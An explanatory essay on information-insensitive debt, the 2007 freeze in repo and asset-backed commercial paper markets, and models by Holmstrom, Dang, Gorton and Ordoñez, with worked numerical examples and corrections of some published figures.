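# Information-insensitive debt, the switch to scrutiny in 2007, and reliance on unchecked AI output

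## Money-like debt and the markets it funded before August 2007

Information-insensitive debt is debt whose buyers have no good reason to investigate what backs it, because anything they could learn would be worth less than the cost of learning it. A checking account is an everyday example, since hardly anyone studies a bank's books before accepting a check. By 2007 large investors also held trillions of dollars in less familiar debt of this kind, some of it backed by American home mortgages through several intermediate steps. Until August of that year, they lent against it for days at a time and made few inquiries.

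In *The Big Short*, the journalist Michael Lewis wondered how Wall Street could trade securities it knew so little about, and why no one asked questions. Holmstrom (2015), in *Understanding the role of debt in the financial system*, argues that a lack of questions is normal for this kind of debt, and that the market is working well when nobody needs to ask them. Holmstrom, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubts the popular explanation that bankers made these securities opaque to cheat investors, because much of the trading took place among Wall Street firms themselves and a fraud on that scale would have needed too many people to keep quiet.

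### The pawnshop

Holmstrom explains the idea through the pawnshop, for which there are Chinese records from around 650 AD. Someone short of cash brings in a watch. The pawnbroker lends money, keeps the watch for perhaps a month, and returns it when the owner repays. The watch is collateral, which the broker may keep or sell if the owner does not repay.

Selling the watch would be harder than borrowing against it. The owner and buyer would have to agree on a price, there may be no good market for used watches, and the owner may value this one more than anyone else does. A loan doesn't require agreement on the watch's exact value. Suppose the watch could sell for anywhere from $300 to $600. A broker who lends $200 does not need to know the exact price, as long as $300 is a safe lower bound. The owner can accept the low figure because repaying the $200 brings back the watch. The haircut is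 the gap between the collateral's estimated value and the loan, as a percentage of that value. If the best estimate is $400, the haircut on the $200 loan is 50 percent.

The broker still has to be able to tell gold from brass. A broker who can't has no safe lower bound on the watch's value, whatever the haircut. The owner also has to trust the broker to return the watch, which may be why, as Holmstrom notes, the early Chinese pawnbrokers were Buddhist monks.

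Let D be the amount due and x the value of the collateral on the due date. Leaving aside any other money the borrower has, the lender ends up with min(x, D), the smaller of the two. The lender's payoff therefore rises dollar for dollar with x until x reaches D, then stays flat. If the watch turns out to be worth $150 against a debt of $200, the lender gets $150 and bears the $50 loss. If it is worth $300 or $600, the lender gets $200 either way. The parties don't have to find out what x is unless the owner defaults.

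Before the due date, the debt is worth somewhat less than D because default remains possible. News about the collateral barely moves the debt's price if the likely values of x are far above D, but can move it a good deal if they are close to D, where the line bends. The debt is then information-sensitive, and a buyer may benefit from investigating the collateral before buying.

The shareholders of a company with assets worth x and debts of D own what is left after the debts are paid, max(x − D, 0). Unlike the lenders, they gain every extra dollar of assets above D, so almost any news about the company affects its share price.

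### Two kinds of market

From this difference Holmstrom argues that stock markets and money markets, the markets for short-term debt that holders treat much like cash, work on opposite principles. People use a stock market to share risk, which requires price discovery, the process by which many traders with different information arrive at a price. Banks and analysts spend billions of dollars a year supporting that process. In a money market, people are trying to get cash or put it somewhere safe, and they trade in large amounts, usually one to one, and in a hurry. An investor can stay out of the stock market for a day without much harm, but a firm that borrows overnight has to borrow again every morning. By Holmstrom's figures, investors trade about $100 billion of shares a day on the New York Stock Exchange. Daily turnover in the repo market, a market for very short loans against securities,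 is several trillion dollars, though much of that only renews existing loans.

Holmstrom thinks so much trading does not require a great deal of information. People stop trading because of adverse selection, the loss an uninformed trader risks when the other side may know more. The buyer of a used car, for example, has reason to wonder why the owner is selling, and will offer less or walk away. Telling everyone everything would solve the problem, but so would what Holmstrom calls symmetric ignorance, where neither side knows more than the other and both know this. Symmetric ignorance is usually much cheaper.

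One of Holmstrom's examples is the diamond company De Beers, which sold rough stones in envelopes, each with a stated weight, color, shape and quality. Buyers could check that the description was accurate, but they could not pick out the best stones, and anyone who turned down an envelope lost the right to buy in future. As a result, nobody spent time on inspection or had to fear that a more expert rival had already taken the good stones. Publishing more detail can even harm such a market, because experts will interpret it better than everyone else and gain the advantage that others fear.

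The De Beers system worked, though, because the company had a reputation for honest dealing and its buyers expected to keep buying from it for years. It is less clear whether reputation and repeat business disciplined the makers of mortgage securities in the same way.

### From a mortgage to a AAA tranche

Ashcraft and Schuermann (2008), in *Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit*, followed one subprime securitization from start to finish. In the second quarter of 2006, New Century Financial, then the second-largest subprime lender in the United States, made 3,949 loans totaling $881 million. Subprime loans are loans to people with poor credit histories. The average loan was about $223,000, and more than half of the borrowers were refinancing. About 88 percent of the loans by value had an interest rate that was fixed for two or three years and could then rise.

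A subsidiary of the investment bank Goldman Sachs bought the loans and sold them to a trust, a legal shell set up to protect investors if New Century or Goldman went bankrupt. The trust raised the money by selling tranches, which are slices of a loan pool, each with a fixed place in the order in which losses fall. The table groups the tranches by their ratings from the agency Standard & Poor's. The interest column gives the margin over LIBOR, a benchmark rate for lending between banks, which stood at 5.32 percent when the trust issued the securities.

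| Tranches | Share of the pool | Losses the pool can take first | Rating | Interest over LIBOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (five classes) | 79.35% | 20.65% | AAA | 0.07 to 0.24 points |
| M-1 to M-3 | 9.20% | 11.45% | AA+ to AA− | 0.30 to 0.32 points |
| M-4 to M-6 | 4.90% | 6.55% | A+ to A− | 0.35 to 0.46 points |
| M-7 to M-9 | 3.45% | 3.10% | BBB+ to BBB− | 0.90 to 2.05 points |
| B-1 and B-2 | 1.70% | 1.40% | BB+ and BB | 2.50 points |
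| X | 1.40% | none | unrated | whatever is left over |

Losses start at the bottom. If the pool lost 5 percent of its value, about $44 million, the X slice, both B tranches and M-9 would be wiped out, and M-8 would lose most of its money. The AAA holders would lose nothing until losses passed 20.65 percent. If each defaulted loan cost the trust 37 cents on the dollar, the figure that analysts at UBS were using in June 2007, about 56 percent of the pool would have to default before losses reached that level. The loans also paid about two percentage points a year more than the trust needed to pay investors and cover its other costs, and that surplus would absorb losses before any tranche did.

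A AAA tranche is therefore like the pawnbroker's loan, with 3,949 mortgages in place of the watch and a haircut of about a fifth. A small rise in losses can wipe out the thin tranches lower down. Holders of M-9, which is only 0.8 percent of the pool, go from full repayment to nothing as losses rise from 3.1 to 3.9 percent.

Investors used the credit rating to judge which part of the line they were on. A rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to fail to pay (some agencies also weigh how much the lender would then lose), and AAA is the highest grade. Ashcraft and Schuermann found no case of an AAA-rated company defaulting within a year, and the agency Moody's put the five-year default rate for such companies at about 8 in 10,000. Standard & Poor's held that AAA should mean the same for a pool of loans as for a company. Investors mostly had to take this on trust because they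 had no way to judge the agencies' models, and the bank that arranged the deal paid for the rating.

New Century knew more about its borrowers than Goldman did, and Goldman knew more about the loans than the investors did. New Century promised to buy back any loan that breached a list of 26 assurances, but a lender can keep such a promise only if it has enough capital. Two funds that later traded the AAA tranche with each other could be equally ignorant about the loans, and comfortable with that if the cushion below the tranche was thick enough to make the earlier sellers' extra knowledge irrelevant.

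### From the tranche to a dollar on demand

Mortgages run for decades, and many of the investors with the most cash wanted it back within days. Two arrangements bridged the gap.

One was asset-backed commercial paper, or ABCP. Commercial paper is short-term debt that large institutions sell to other large institutions. The seller of ABCP is a program, or conduit, which is a shell company, usually managed by a bank, that borrows this way to fund loans or securities. Many programs held ordinary business loans and unpaid customer bills. Others bought securities, including AAA tranches. Covitz, Liang and Suarez (2009), in *The Evolution of a Financial Crisis*, cite Moody's reports that about a quarter of such programs' assets were highly rated private mortgage securities, which the government-sponsored mortgage agencies did not back. The programs often did not disclose which of these securities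 they held, because they regarded their holdings as a proprietary strategy. Since the paper fell due long before the assets did, a program relied on rollover, replacing maturing debt with new debt. Most had a bank's promise to pay if they could not find buyers for new paper.

The other arrangement was the repo, short for repurchase agreement. A securities dealer sells a bond and agrees to buy it back at a set price, often the next day. This is effectively a loan, with the bond as collateral and the difference between the two prices as interest. The lender is often an investor with excess cash. *Haircuts* (Gorton and Metrick, 2010) describes the repo as a kind of bank deposit. An investor who hands over $90 million and receives bonds worth $100 million has made a deposit with a haircut of 10 percent. If the dealer fails, the investor can sell the bonds without waiting for a bankruptcy court.

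Actual haircuts were smaller than in that example. In Gorton and Metrick's data, from a single large dealer, haircuts on loans between banks were zero before the crisis for every class of collateral, including subprime securities. A zero haircut is easier to defend for a AAA tranche, which already had a cushion against losses, than for the lower-rated mortgage securities in the same data, which had a much smaller one.

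Money market funds were at the far end of the chain. They pool customers' cash, buy short-term debt with it, and aim to let customers redeem their shares at $1 each on any day. The funds held $2.4 trillion at the start of 2007, according to Kacperczyk and Schnabl (2010), and had no government insurance. US rules limited their commercial paper to the top two short-term ratings and capped holdings from any one issuer at 5 percent of assets. The rules also kept them from buying long-term assets such as mortgage securities, but they could buy ABCP from a program that owned such securities. In January 2007 the taxable funds had $634 billion in commercial paper of all kinds and another $390 billion in repo, together just over half of their assets.

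To find out what backed a share, a fund customer would have had to trace it from the fund to the program, from the program to the tranche, and from the tranche to several thousand households. This was difficult partly because the funds, as Holmstrom points out, had to report the value of their holdings only once a quarter, with a 30-day delay.

### Why large depositors wanted such claims

A household can keep its savings in an insured bank account, but deposit insurance has a limit that is too low for a pension fund or a big company. DiVito (2023), in testimony to the US Senate, gave the current limit as $250,000. Even at that limit, a corporate treasurer with $500 million would need accounts at 2,000 banks to insure all of it.

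Short-term government debt is the obvious substitute, but there was too little of it. Pozsar (2011), in *Institutional Cash Pools and the Triffin Dilemma of the U.S. Banking System*, estimated that between 2003 and 2008 large cash holders' demand for short-term, government-guaranteed securities exceeded the supply by at least $1.5 trillion. Private firms filled the gap with repo, ABCP and similar claims. Holmstrom describes the result as parking space for money from abroad and from American institutions, created because houses with little debt on them could back safe securities.

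Regulators also gave banks a reason to set up ABCP programs by requiring them to hold less capital against assets in a program than against the same assets on their own books. Kacperczyk and Schnabl cite research that treats this saving as an important driver of the market's growth. This explanation is compatible with the previous one, because the capital rules help explain why banks set up programs instead of borrowing more themselves, but not why investors wanted to buy the paper.

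By the summer of 2007, almost $1.2 trillion of ABCP was outstanding, nearly double the amount three years earlier. The repo market was probably several times larger, but no official count covered all of it. Gorton and Metrick thought $12 trillion was likely. The government surveyed only the dealers that trade directly with the Federal Reserve, and they reported $4.5 trillion in March 2008.

Most of this lending was very short-term. Covitz and colleagues report that more than half of the ABCP sold on a given day matured within 1 to 4 days, and that the average maturity of all paper outstanding was about 30 days. The short maturities were much of the attraction for money funds, because a holder who wanted out could wait a day or two and decline to lend again, without having to find a buyer or negotiate a price.

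In a comment published with Holmstrom's paper, Ernst-Ludwig von Thadden, an economist at the University of Mannheim, argues that these short terms matter more than Holmstrom allows. He imagines a bond that pays a fixed sum every year forever and never repays the principal. It is debt, and insensitive to information, but its holders are never due more than one year's payment at a time, which at an interest rate of 5 percent is a twentieth of the principal. Overnight lenders are due the whole principal every day, and each day they decide whether to lend it again.

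## Why a lender may choose not to investigate

An overnight lender decides each morning whether to lend again and could investigate the collateral first. There is nothing to learn if the debt can't default, but if it can, bad news may make an investigation worth the cost.

### Riskless debt for people who know less

Gorton and Pennacchi (1990), in *Financial Intermediaries and Liquidity Creation*, asked how people who know little can trade safely with people who know more. Most investors in their model put their savings into productive capital before they know when they will need the money. Some later need it at once and sell their capital to others who can wait. A small group of insiders knows whether the capital will pay a high or a low return and how many people are selling because they need cash. Everyone else has to guess both from the market price.

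The insiders can profit from the confusion. Suppose the return will be low and few people need cash. The insiders then sell just enough of their own capital to bring the price to what it would be if the return were going to be high and many people needed cash. Buyers can't tell these two situations apart, so they overpay when the return turns out to be low. They keep buying because the purchase still pays on average at that price.

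Gorton and Pennacchi's remedy is a bank that issues both deposits and shares. The bank promises its depositors no more than its assets will yield if the return is low. If assets of $100 million will be worth at least $90 million, for example, the bank can promise depositors $90 million in total and pay it whatever happens. The insiders buy the shares and receive the rest. Because a deposit pays the same whether the return is high or low, people who need cash can trade with deposits without losing money to anyone better informed. Anyone who still offers capital for sale is probably an insider who knows its return will be low, so buyers stay away.

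The insiders agree to this because depositors accept a return below what the assets earn on average, which leaves more for the shareholders. The insiders' money must also be enough to absorb the possible losses. If it isn't, the government can insure the deposits or issue its own bonds, since it can raise taxes to pay.

The model explains why people want debt that cannot default, but not why they might stop wanting it, since such debt cannot cause a crisis. It also doesn't quite fit the AAA tranches of 2006, which were well protected against losses but not riskless.

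### When the lender can look

*Ignorance, Debt and Financial Crises* (Dang, Gorton and Holmström, 2020) models debt that can default. The model, which circulated in drafts from 2009, has three people and three dates.

- At date 0, A owns a project that will pay an uncertain amount x at date 2, but A has nothing to spend now. B has goods to spare and uses them to buy a claim on the project from A.
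- At date 1, everyone hears the same public news, z, about which values of x are likely. B now needs cash and has only the claim on A's project. C has goods to spend, so B offers C a new security with that claim as collateral.
- At date 2, the project pays x. C receives what the new security promises, as far as the collateral covers it. B gets whatever else A owes, and A keeps the remainder.

B values each of the first k units of date-1 goods at 1 + α and all other goods at 1 per unit. So k is the amount B needs to raise, and α measures how badly B needs it. B could be a bank whose depositors are about to withdraw k, or a securities dealer borrowing from C through a repo.

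B sets the terms of the offer, and C can only accept or refuse. Before answering, C can pay a cost γ to learn x, which A and B cannot learn.

The risk for B is that C will check x and accept the offer only if x is high. Both sides start out equally ignorant and neither deceives the other, but adverse selection still arises because B's offer gives C a reason to find out x.

B would be better off if neither of them knew x and, perhaps less obviously, would be better off that way than if both knew it. Dang, Gorton and Holmström (2009) prove this for a simpler version with two people in *Opacity and the Optimality of Debt for Liquidity Provision*. Suppose an asset is equally likely to pay 0.10 or 0.70, and its owner needs 0.30 now. If everyone knows the payoff in advance, the owner can raise only 0.10 in the bad case and takes 0.30 in the good one, an average of 0.20. If nobody knows, the owner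 can raise 0.30 every time by promising the buyer 0.10 in the bad case and 0.50 in the good one. Bad news reduces what the owner can raise, but good news doesn't help someone who needs only 0.30. The result doesn't depend on anyone disliking risk, unlike the economist Jack Hirshleifer's earlier finding that information can make insurance impossible.

### What looking is worth

Suppose B offers C a security that will pay s(x), at a price p no higher than the security's expected value. C would buy it without looking, because on average the purchase pays. Looking can help C only by revealing that s(x) is going to be less than p, so that C can refuse and save the difference. The value of information, π, is the average saving:

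π = E[max(p − s(x), 0)]

E is the average over all possible values of x, weighted by their probability. Outcomes in which C would lose nothing count as zero. C investigates if π is greater than γ.

If p is above the expected value, C would refuse to buy if it did not look, so looking helps only when it reveals that s(x) is greater than p. The value of information is then E[max(s(x) − p, 0)]. The two formulas give the same number when the price equals the expected value.

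Dang, Gorton and Holmstrom (2019), in *The Information View of Financial Crises*, use a simple case to explain why lenders respond to bad news by lending less. In round numbers, a lender makes a $1 million loan against collateral that has a one in a thousand chance of being worthless and is otherwise ample. Inspecting the collateral first would save the lender $1 million once in every thousand loans, so it is worth $1,000 a loan. If inspection costs $5,000, the lender doesn't do it. If the chance of worthless collateral rises to one in a hundred, inspection is worth $10,000, which is more than it costs.

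The lender could cover the higher average loss by charging about one extra percentage point of interest, but investigating would still be worth $10,000, because it would save $1 million on one loan in every hundred. Halving the loan brings the value of investigating back down to $5,000. If q is the chance that the collateral is worthless and γ is the cost of investigating, the largest loan that nobody has reason to investigate is L = γ/q. Lenders can also ask for more collateral or safer collateral, or lend for a shorter time.

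A security is fully information-insensitive only if nobody gains by investigating it and everybody knows this. American banknotes before the Civil War did not qualify. Hundreds of banks issued their own notes, which traded at varying discounts away from the issuing bank. Dang and colleagues, drawing on a history written in 1896, describe how a merchant would look up a note in a newspaper called a detector and then hold it to the light. Banks filed notes on pins, so a note with many small holes had often been through a bank and was probably good. The whole check took two or three minutes per note.

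### Why debt, and why debt as its collateral

The security B offers C could be a share of whatever B's claim pays, a debt, or something more elaborate. Dang and colleagues show that among securities with the same expected value and price, debt gives C the least reason to investigate.

The proof is short if the price is no higher than the expected value. C loses only in outcomes where the security pays less than its price. In those outcomes debt pays C everything the collateral yields, which is the most any security can pay, so no other security can have a smaller average loss. The result also holds at higher prices. The average profit C could find by looking, minus the average loss C could avoid, always equals the expected value minus the price. This difference is the same for any two securities with the same expected value and price, so the one with the smaller average loss also has the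 smaller average profit.

The advantage of borrowing can be large. In the paper's main example, B has bought a bond from A that pays x, up to a maximum of 1.00. Suppose that after bad news, x is equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 1.2, so the bond is worth 0.68. B needs 0.30. If B sells C 44 percent of the bond to raise it, C loses whenever the bond pays less than 0.68, and the value of information is 0.051. If B instead borrows 0.30 against the whole bond, C loses only when the bond pays less than 0.30, and the value of information is 0.005. If investigating costs 0.001, B can raise at most about 0.006 by selling part of the bond at a fair price without giving C a reason to investigate, but about 0.245 by borrowing.

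This proof assumes that C can learn x exactly. Only payoffs below the price then matter, so a security that resembles debt up to that price and keeps rising slowly afterward may do as well. Dang and colleagues find a more realistic version harder to solve but more favorable to debt. In that version, C learns only how likely x is to come from a good distribution rather than a bad one. C therefore cares about the gap between the security's average payoffs under the two distributions, and high payoffs affect that gap too. Debt has the smallest gap because its payoff stops rising once C is repaid in full. Debt is then strictly the best choice, provided that the likelihood of x under the good distribution, relative to the bad one, increases with x.

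B also has to choose what to buy from A at date 0, before the news. B has 1.00 to spend and the project is worth 1.60 on average, so B can buy either the bond or 62.5 percent of the project. After the bad news, the bond is worth 0.68 and the share of the project about 0.44. After worse news, with x anywhere from 0 to 0.8, the bond is worth 0.40 and the share 0.25, which is less than B needs. The bond keeps more of its value because its owner is paid before A when the project pays little. After the bad news, the bond also supports a loan of 0.245 that C has no reason to investigate, compared with 0.16 for the share.

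Dang and colleagues call this arrangement debt-on-debt. Examples include a repo against a AAA tranche and ABCP issued to fund one. They add that a share of the project would leave B short of cash even after good news, but this doesn't follow from their own figures. Good news in the example means x is at least 1.2, and 62.5 percent of that is 0.75, more than enough to cover a loan of 0.30.

### Three kinds of news

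In the example, k is 0.30 and γ is 0.001. At date 0 everyone expects good news, since each of the two kinds of bad news has a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring. The table shows B's position at date 1 after each kind.

| News | Possible values of x, all equally likely | Value of B's bond | Value of information if B borrows 0.30 | Most B can borrow, up to 0.30, without C looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
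| Good | 1.2 to 2.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Bad | 0.2 to 1.2 | 0.68 | 0.005 | 0.245 |
| Worst | 0 to 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.056 | 0.040 |

After good news, the project always pays enough to cover the bond in full, so a lender has nothing to find out. B could even borrow 1.00 against the bond with no haircut. Gorton and Metrick found such loans against subprime securities before the crisis.

After the bad news, C loses on a loan of 0.30 only if x falls between 0.20 and 0.30. The chance of this is one in ten, and the average loss when it happens is 0.05, so looking is worth 0.005, five times what it costs. B has to reduce the loan until looking is worth no more than 0.001. For a loan of size p, the chance of a loss is p − 0.2 and the average loss is half of that, so the largest loan B can get without C looking satisfies (p − 0.2)²/2 = 0.001, which gives p of about 0.245.

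After the worst news, the same calculation, p²/1.6 = 0.001, gives p = 0.04. The haircut, as a share of the bond's value, is 64 percent after the bad news and 90 percent after the worst.

B is solvent in every row, because its bond is always worth more than 0.30, but it still can't raise the money. Dang and colleagues conclude that requiring a bank to hold more capital may keep it solvent without ensuring that it can borrow.

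The size of the effect depends heavily on the numbers chosen. If looking cost 0.005, B could borrow the full 0.30 after the bad news. If it cost almost nothing, B could borrow only 0.20, the least the bond could pay, which is the safe lower bound that Holmstrom's pawnbroker relies on. B can borrow the other 0.045 only because C would have to pay to look. The loan almost disappears after the worst news because the bond might then pay nothing, which leaves no safe lower bound.

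Full public knowledge would help B in both bad cases. If everyone learned x at date 1 at no cost, B would raise the smaller of 0.30 and what the bond was going to pay. This averages 0.295 after the bad news and 0.244 after the worst, well above the 0.245 and 0.04 that B can borrow when C might investigate privately. B still does best, raising 0.30, when nobody knows x, but that is possible only if C has no reason to investigate. Dang and colleagues' warning about disclosure is narrower than the phrase "ignorance is bliss" suggests, because it concerns imperfect public information, which reveals that something may be wrong but leaves the details for C to find.

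### Borrow less, or let the lender look

B can keep asking for 0.30 rather than shrink the loan. B would then expect C to investigate, and would offer terms good enough to cover C's cost of doing so.

After the worst news, B would ask for 0.30 and promise to repay about 0.302. C would pay 0.001 to learn x and refuse to lend if x was below 0.30, which has a probability of 0.375. Otherwise C would lend, sure of getting the money back, which is why the promised repayment can be so close to 0.30.

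Dang and colleagues give different figures, a promised repayment of 0.34 and a 0.3875 chance of no trade, but these don't follow from their formulas. Counting C's profit only when x falls between 0.30 and the promised amount gives 0.34, but C also profits at every higher value of x, where the debt pays in full.

B's choice depends on α, the extra value of each unit raised at date 1. After the worst news, B gains 0.04α from a loan of 0.04. If B lets C investigate, B gains 0.30α with a probability of 0.625, or 0.1875α on average, but in effect pays the investigation's cost of 0.001. Letting C investigate is therefore better for B if α is above about 0.007. After the milder bad news, this threshold rises to about 0.04 because B has less to gain by raising the full amount.

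The paper states that B shrinks the loan when α is 1.003 and lets C look when it is 1.4. These numbers make sense only as values of 1 + α, which correspond to premiums of 0.3 percent and 40 percent. If α itself were 1.003, the premium would be 100.3 percent, and B would certainly let C look. The slip may be left over from the 2009 draft, in which Dang and colleagues used α for the whole multiplier.

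An observer could tell these two responses apart. If borrowers shrink their loans, no one investigates, and every borrower with the same kind of collateral raises less. If borrowers let lenders investigate, some raise the full amount and others get nothing.

A study by Pérignon, Thesmar and Vuillemey, described in Dang and colleagues' 2019 review, provides evidence of the latter. It covers European certificates of deposit, a form of short-term bank debt, between 2008 and 2014. The market as a whole never froze, but some banks lost much or all of this funding. Those banks' performance later tended to get worse, so lenders seem to have had some information about them. Interest rates differed little from bank to bank, so lenders were mostly deciding whether to lend, not what to charge.

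The review also covers research by Gallagher and colleagues on American money market funds in 2011, when investors were worried about European banks. Online visits to the funds' official filings rose sharply, almost entirely for funds with many institutional investors, and those funds also had the largest withdrawals. Less expert investors did not check the filings or withdraw their money. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that these studies go beyond their model, which does not distinguish expert from inexpert lenders or allow some banks to lose funding while others keep it.

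### How sudden the change is

Dang and colleagues call a financial crisis in their model "a discontinuous event". In the example, B's borrowing does fall abruptly, from 0.30 to 0.245 or 0.04, but the news is also abrupt. The lowest possible value of x drops straight from 1.2 to 0.2 or to zero.

Suppose instead that x is equally likely to take any value from a to a + 1, and that the news gradually worsens, lowering a. B can borrow the full 0.30 until a falls to about 0.255. Below that, the largest loan that C won't investigate is a + 0.045, so each further drop of 0.01 in a reduces the loan by 0.01. Borrowing starts to fall at that point, but it doesn't drop suddenly. The simpler formula L = γ/q behaves the same way, since a small rise in q makes L only a little smaller.

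Bad news that arrives gradually can still have a large effect. As a falls from 0.255 to 0.20, B's bond loses about 6 percent of its value, but the loan shrinks by 18 percent. This supports Dang and colleagues' claim that worry about investigation amplifies bad news, though not their claim that it does so discontinuously.

A real jump can occur when B switches from one response to the other. Suppose α is 0.02. As a falls, B at first takes a smaller loan, which shrinks to about 0.21 when a reaches 0.165. Just below that point, B does better to ask for 0.30 and let C investigate. A tiny change in the news therefore replaces a sure loan of 0.21 with an 86 percent chance of 0.30 and a 14 percent chance of nothing. The average amount B raises goes up from 0.21 to 0.26, so the change would not look like a collapse if borrowers had unrelated collateral. But if they all held claims on the same project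 and C discovered it was a poor one, they would all be left without a loan at once.

The news itself could also cause a jump. Public information often arrives in large pieces, such as a rating cut or the failure of a well-known fund, and one such announcement could take collateral from well above the danger point to well below it. The model would then predict a sudden fall in lending, but only because people learned the bad news suddenly. Dang and colleagues point out that the timing would be hard to predict even with good data on collateral, because a regulator generally can't observe how urgently borrowers need cash or how much it costs lenders to investigate.

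### When cheap checking helps

An older theory of debt reaches the opposite conclusion about the cost of checking. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considered an investor in a firm whose earnings only the owner can see. The owner could always claim that the year went badly. An audit would reveal the truth, but at a cost.

Townsend looked for the best contract that the owner would have no reason to break. The contract he found requires a fixed payment with no audit when the firm does well, and an audit followed by a smaller payment when earnings fall below a certain level. This is ordinary debt, with the audit corresponding to bankruptcy, and it saves the cost of auditing in good years. Townsend also found that auditing only a random selection of the reports of low earnings could work better, because the threat of an audit is enough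 to keep the owner honest.

In this setting, cheaper checking is always better. In one of Townsend's examples, an audit costs a fixed fraction of the relief the owner receives in a bad year. If the fraction is zero, the parties check every time and share the risk fully. As the fraction approaches one, they check less and less until a contract is pointless. By contrast, Dang and colleagues write of C's investigation, "A cost of infinity would be best."

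The theories disagree because they deal with different kinds of checking. Townsend's audit happens after the firm has earned its money, at a time both parties agreed on in advance, and both learn the result. C investigates before the trade and is the only one who learns the result. Both kinds can matter for the same loan. A pawnbroker needs to value and sell a watch at low cost after a default, but a customer in a hurry is better off if the broker has no reason to study the watch closely before lending.

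Even in Dang and colleagues' model, raising the cost of investigating does not always help the borrower. In the earlier bad-news example, with α at 0.4, B needs cash badly enough to let C investigate at a cost of 0.001. Raising the cost to 0.002 makes B slightly worse off, because B still lets C investigate and has to cover the larger bill. Once the cost is a little above 0.002, B switches to a smaller loan that C won't investigate. Further increases help B until the cost reaches 0.005, when B can borrow the full 0.30. Making securities slightly harder to understand could therefore leave borrowers paying more for investigations without preventing them.

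### A single lender

C is the only lender in the model and lends only once. In a real money market, a borrower depends on many lenders, and each may refuse to renew a loan for fear that the others will refuse too. Dang and colleagues deliberately leave out this kind of run, which other economists had already studied. In their account, other people's beliefs matter only because someone might investigate.

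Dang and colleagues describe a loss of confidence in which traders suspect that someone else knows more, but their mathematical model captures that fear only in part. In the model, B knows exactly what it costs C to investigate, so B can work out whether C will. When B shrinks the loan, both know that C has learned nothing. Real lenders don't know one another's costs, so they might refuse collateral that nobody had investigated.

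The model also assumes that everyone agrees at the start on how likely each value of x is. It does not cover how they came to know this, whether their knowledge goes out of date, or where the accurate bad news that B and C hear at date 1 comes from.

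## How unexamined collateral builds up in good years

Lenders' knowledge of collateral goes out of date unless someone renews it. *Collateral Crises* (Gorton and Ordoñez, 2012; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2014) builds a theory of credit booms and crashes on this idea. The theory is meant to explain why modest bad news sometimes does an economy great damage and at other times does none. In the theory, the damage depends on how long lenders have gone without examining the collateral.

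### Land that may have oil under it

The borrowers in the model are firms that each have a project and a plot of land, but no money to invest. Good land has oil under it, and bad land is worth nothing. Nobody can tell them apart by looking, though everyone agrees on the probability p that a particular plot is good. Anyone can pay a cost γ to drill and find out. The lenders are households, which have money but can't run projects. Because a firm could hide its earnings and refuse to repay, households lend against its land, which it can't hide.

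In the paper's numerical example, a project needs an investment of 7. It returns three times the investment with 60 percent probability and otherwise returns nothing, so the average profit is 80 percent of the investment. Good land is worth 15, drilling costs 0.35, and 92 percent of land is good.

A lender who hasn't drilled loses the whole loan if the project fails and the land turns out to be bad. If f is the chance that the project fails and K the size of the loan, drilling first is worth

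(1 − p) × f × K

to the lender, who drills if this is more than γ. For an average plot and a full loan it comes to 0.08 × 0.4 × 7 = 0.224, which is less than 0.35. Nobody drills, and the firm gets its 7. The same is true of any plot with p above 0.875.

If p is lower than that, the firm has the same two options as the borrower in Dang and colleagues' model. It can cut the loan to K = γ / ((1 − p) × f), or to the land's expected value if that is smaller. Or it can cover the cost of drilling and get the full 7 if the land is good. Since each unit borrowed earns 0.8 on average, the firm does better to allow drilling if

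0.8 × (7p − K) > γ

where K is the reduced loan. In the example this holds for p between about 0.22 and 0.84. Between 0.84 and 0.875 the firm prefers the smaller loan. Below 0.22 it also takes a small loan, because the land is too unlikely to be good to justify the cost of drilling.

Borrowers therefore want collateral that looks good and is expensive to examine. A plot with an 80 percent chance of being good could support a full loan if drilling cost 0.56 instead of 0.35. Gorton and Ordoñez suggest that an economy running short of its best collateral turns to worse collateral and makes that collateral harder to examine. They offer this as a reason for the complexity of mortgage securities, but their model does not cover how securities are designed.

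### How knowledge decays

At the start, everyone knows which plots are good, so the 92 percent of firms with good land can borrow and the other 8 percent can't. Each year after that, the quality of 10 percent of the plots is redrawn at random. A redrawn plot has a 92 percent chance of being good, regardless of its earlier quality. Everyone can see which plots have been redrawn, but they would have to drill to learn the new quality, and nobody has a reason to drill.

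After t years without drilling, people still know the quality of 0.9^t of the plots, which is 59 percent after five years, 35 percent after ten and about half a percent after fifty. The 10 percent rate is an illustration, not an estimate for any real market. Knowledge disappears much faster than the land changes. Most redrawn plots are good both before and after, so only about 1.5 percent of all plots switch between good and bad in a year.

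Once a bad plot's quality has been redrawn, lenders treat the plot as average and its owner can borrow. The share of firms with loans rises from 92 percent to 97 percent after ten years and to nearly 100 percent after fifty. Output minus what firms invest eventually grows by almost 9 percent, although the land is no better than at the start. Lenders know that 8 percent of unexamined plots are bad, and they ask for enough land to make up for it.

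### The same shock in different years

Now suppose that 10 percent of all good land suddenly turns bad. Everyone knows this has happened, but no one knows which plots are affected. A plot that people knew to be good now has a 90 percent chance of being good. This is still above 87.5 percent, so its owner can borrow as before. An unexamined plot's chance of being good falls from 92 percent to 82.8 percent, which is low enough for the firm to let the lender drill. About 17 percent of the firms with unexamined plots then find they can't borrow at all.

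The damage therefore depends on how many plots are unexamined when the shock arrives. The table shows the immediate fall in output, net of investment and drilling costs, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Share of good land that turns bad | What happens to loans on unexamined land | Shock at the start | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | No change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
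| 8% | Firms borrow 5.7 instead of 7 | 0 | 8% | 12% | 19% |
| 10% | Lenders drill | 0 | 10% | 16% | 23% |

In the model, a shock that would do no harm at the start of the boom cuts output by almost a quarter at the end of it. This happens only if the boom is long and the shock is big enough. Losing less than about 4.9 percent of the good land leaves even unexamined plots above 0.875. A slightly larger loss does little damage, and the damage grows steadily with the size of the shock.

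Gorton and Ordoñez use a shock of 9 percent to illustrate firms cutting their loans to avoid drilling. But by their formulas, a 9 percent shock is just large enough to make firms prefer drilling, while an 8 percent shock is too small.

The economy can also recover faster from the larger shock. Drilling restores knowledge of which plots are good, so their owners can borrow in full again the next year. If nobody drills, doubts about each plot last until its next redraw. When a shock hits after fifty years, output a year later is 17 percent below its earlier level if the shock was 8 percent, but 15 percent below if it was 10 percent.

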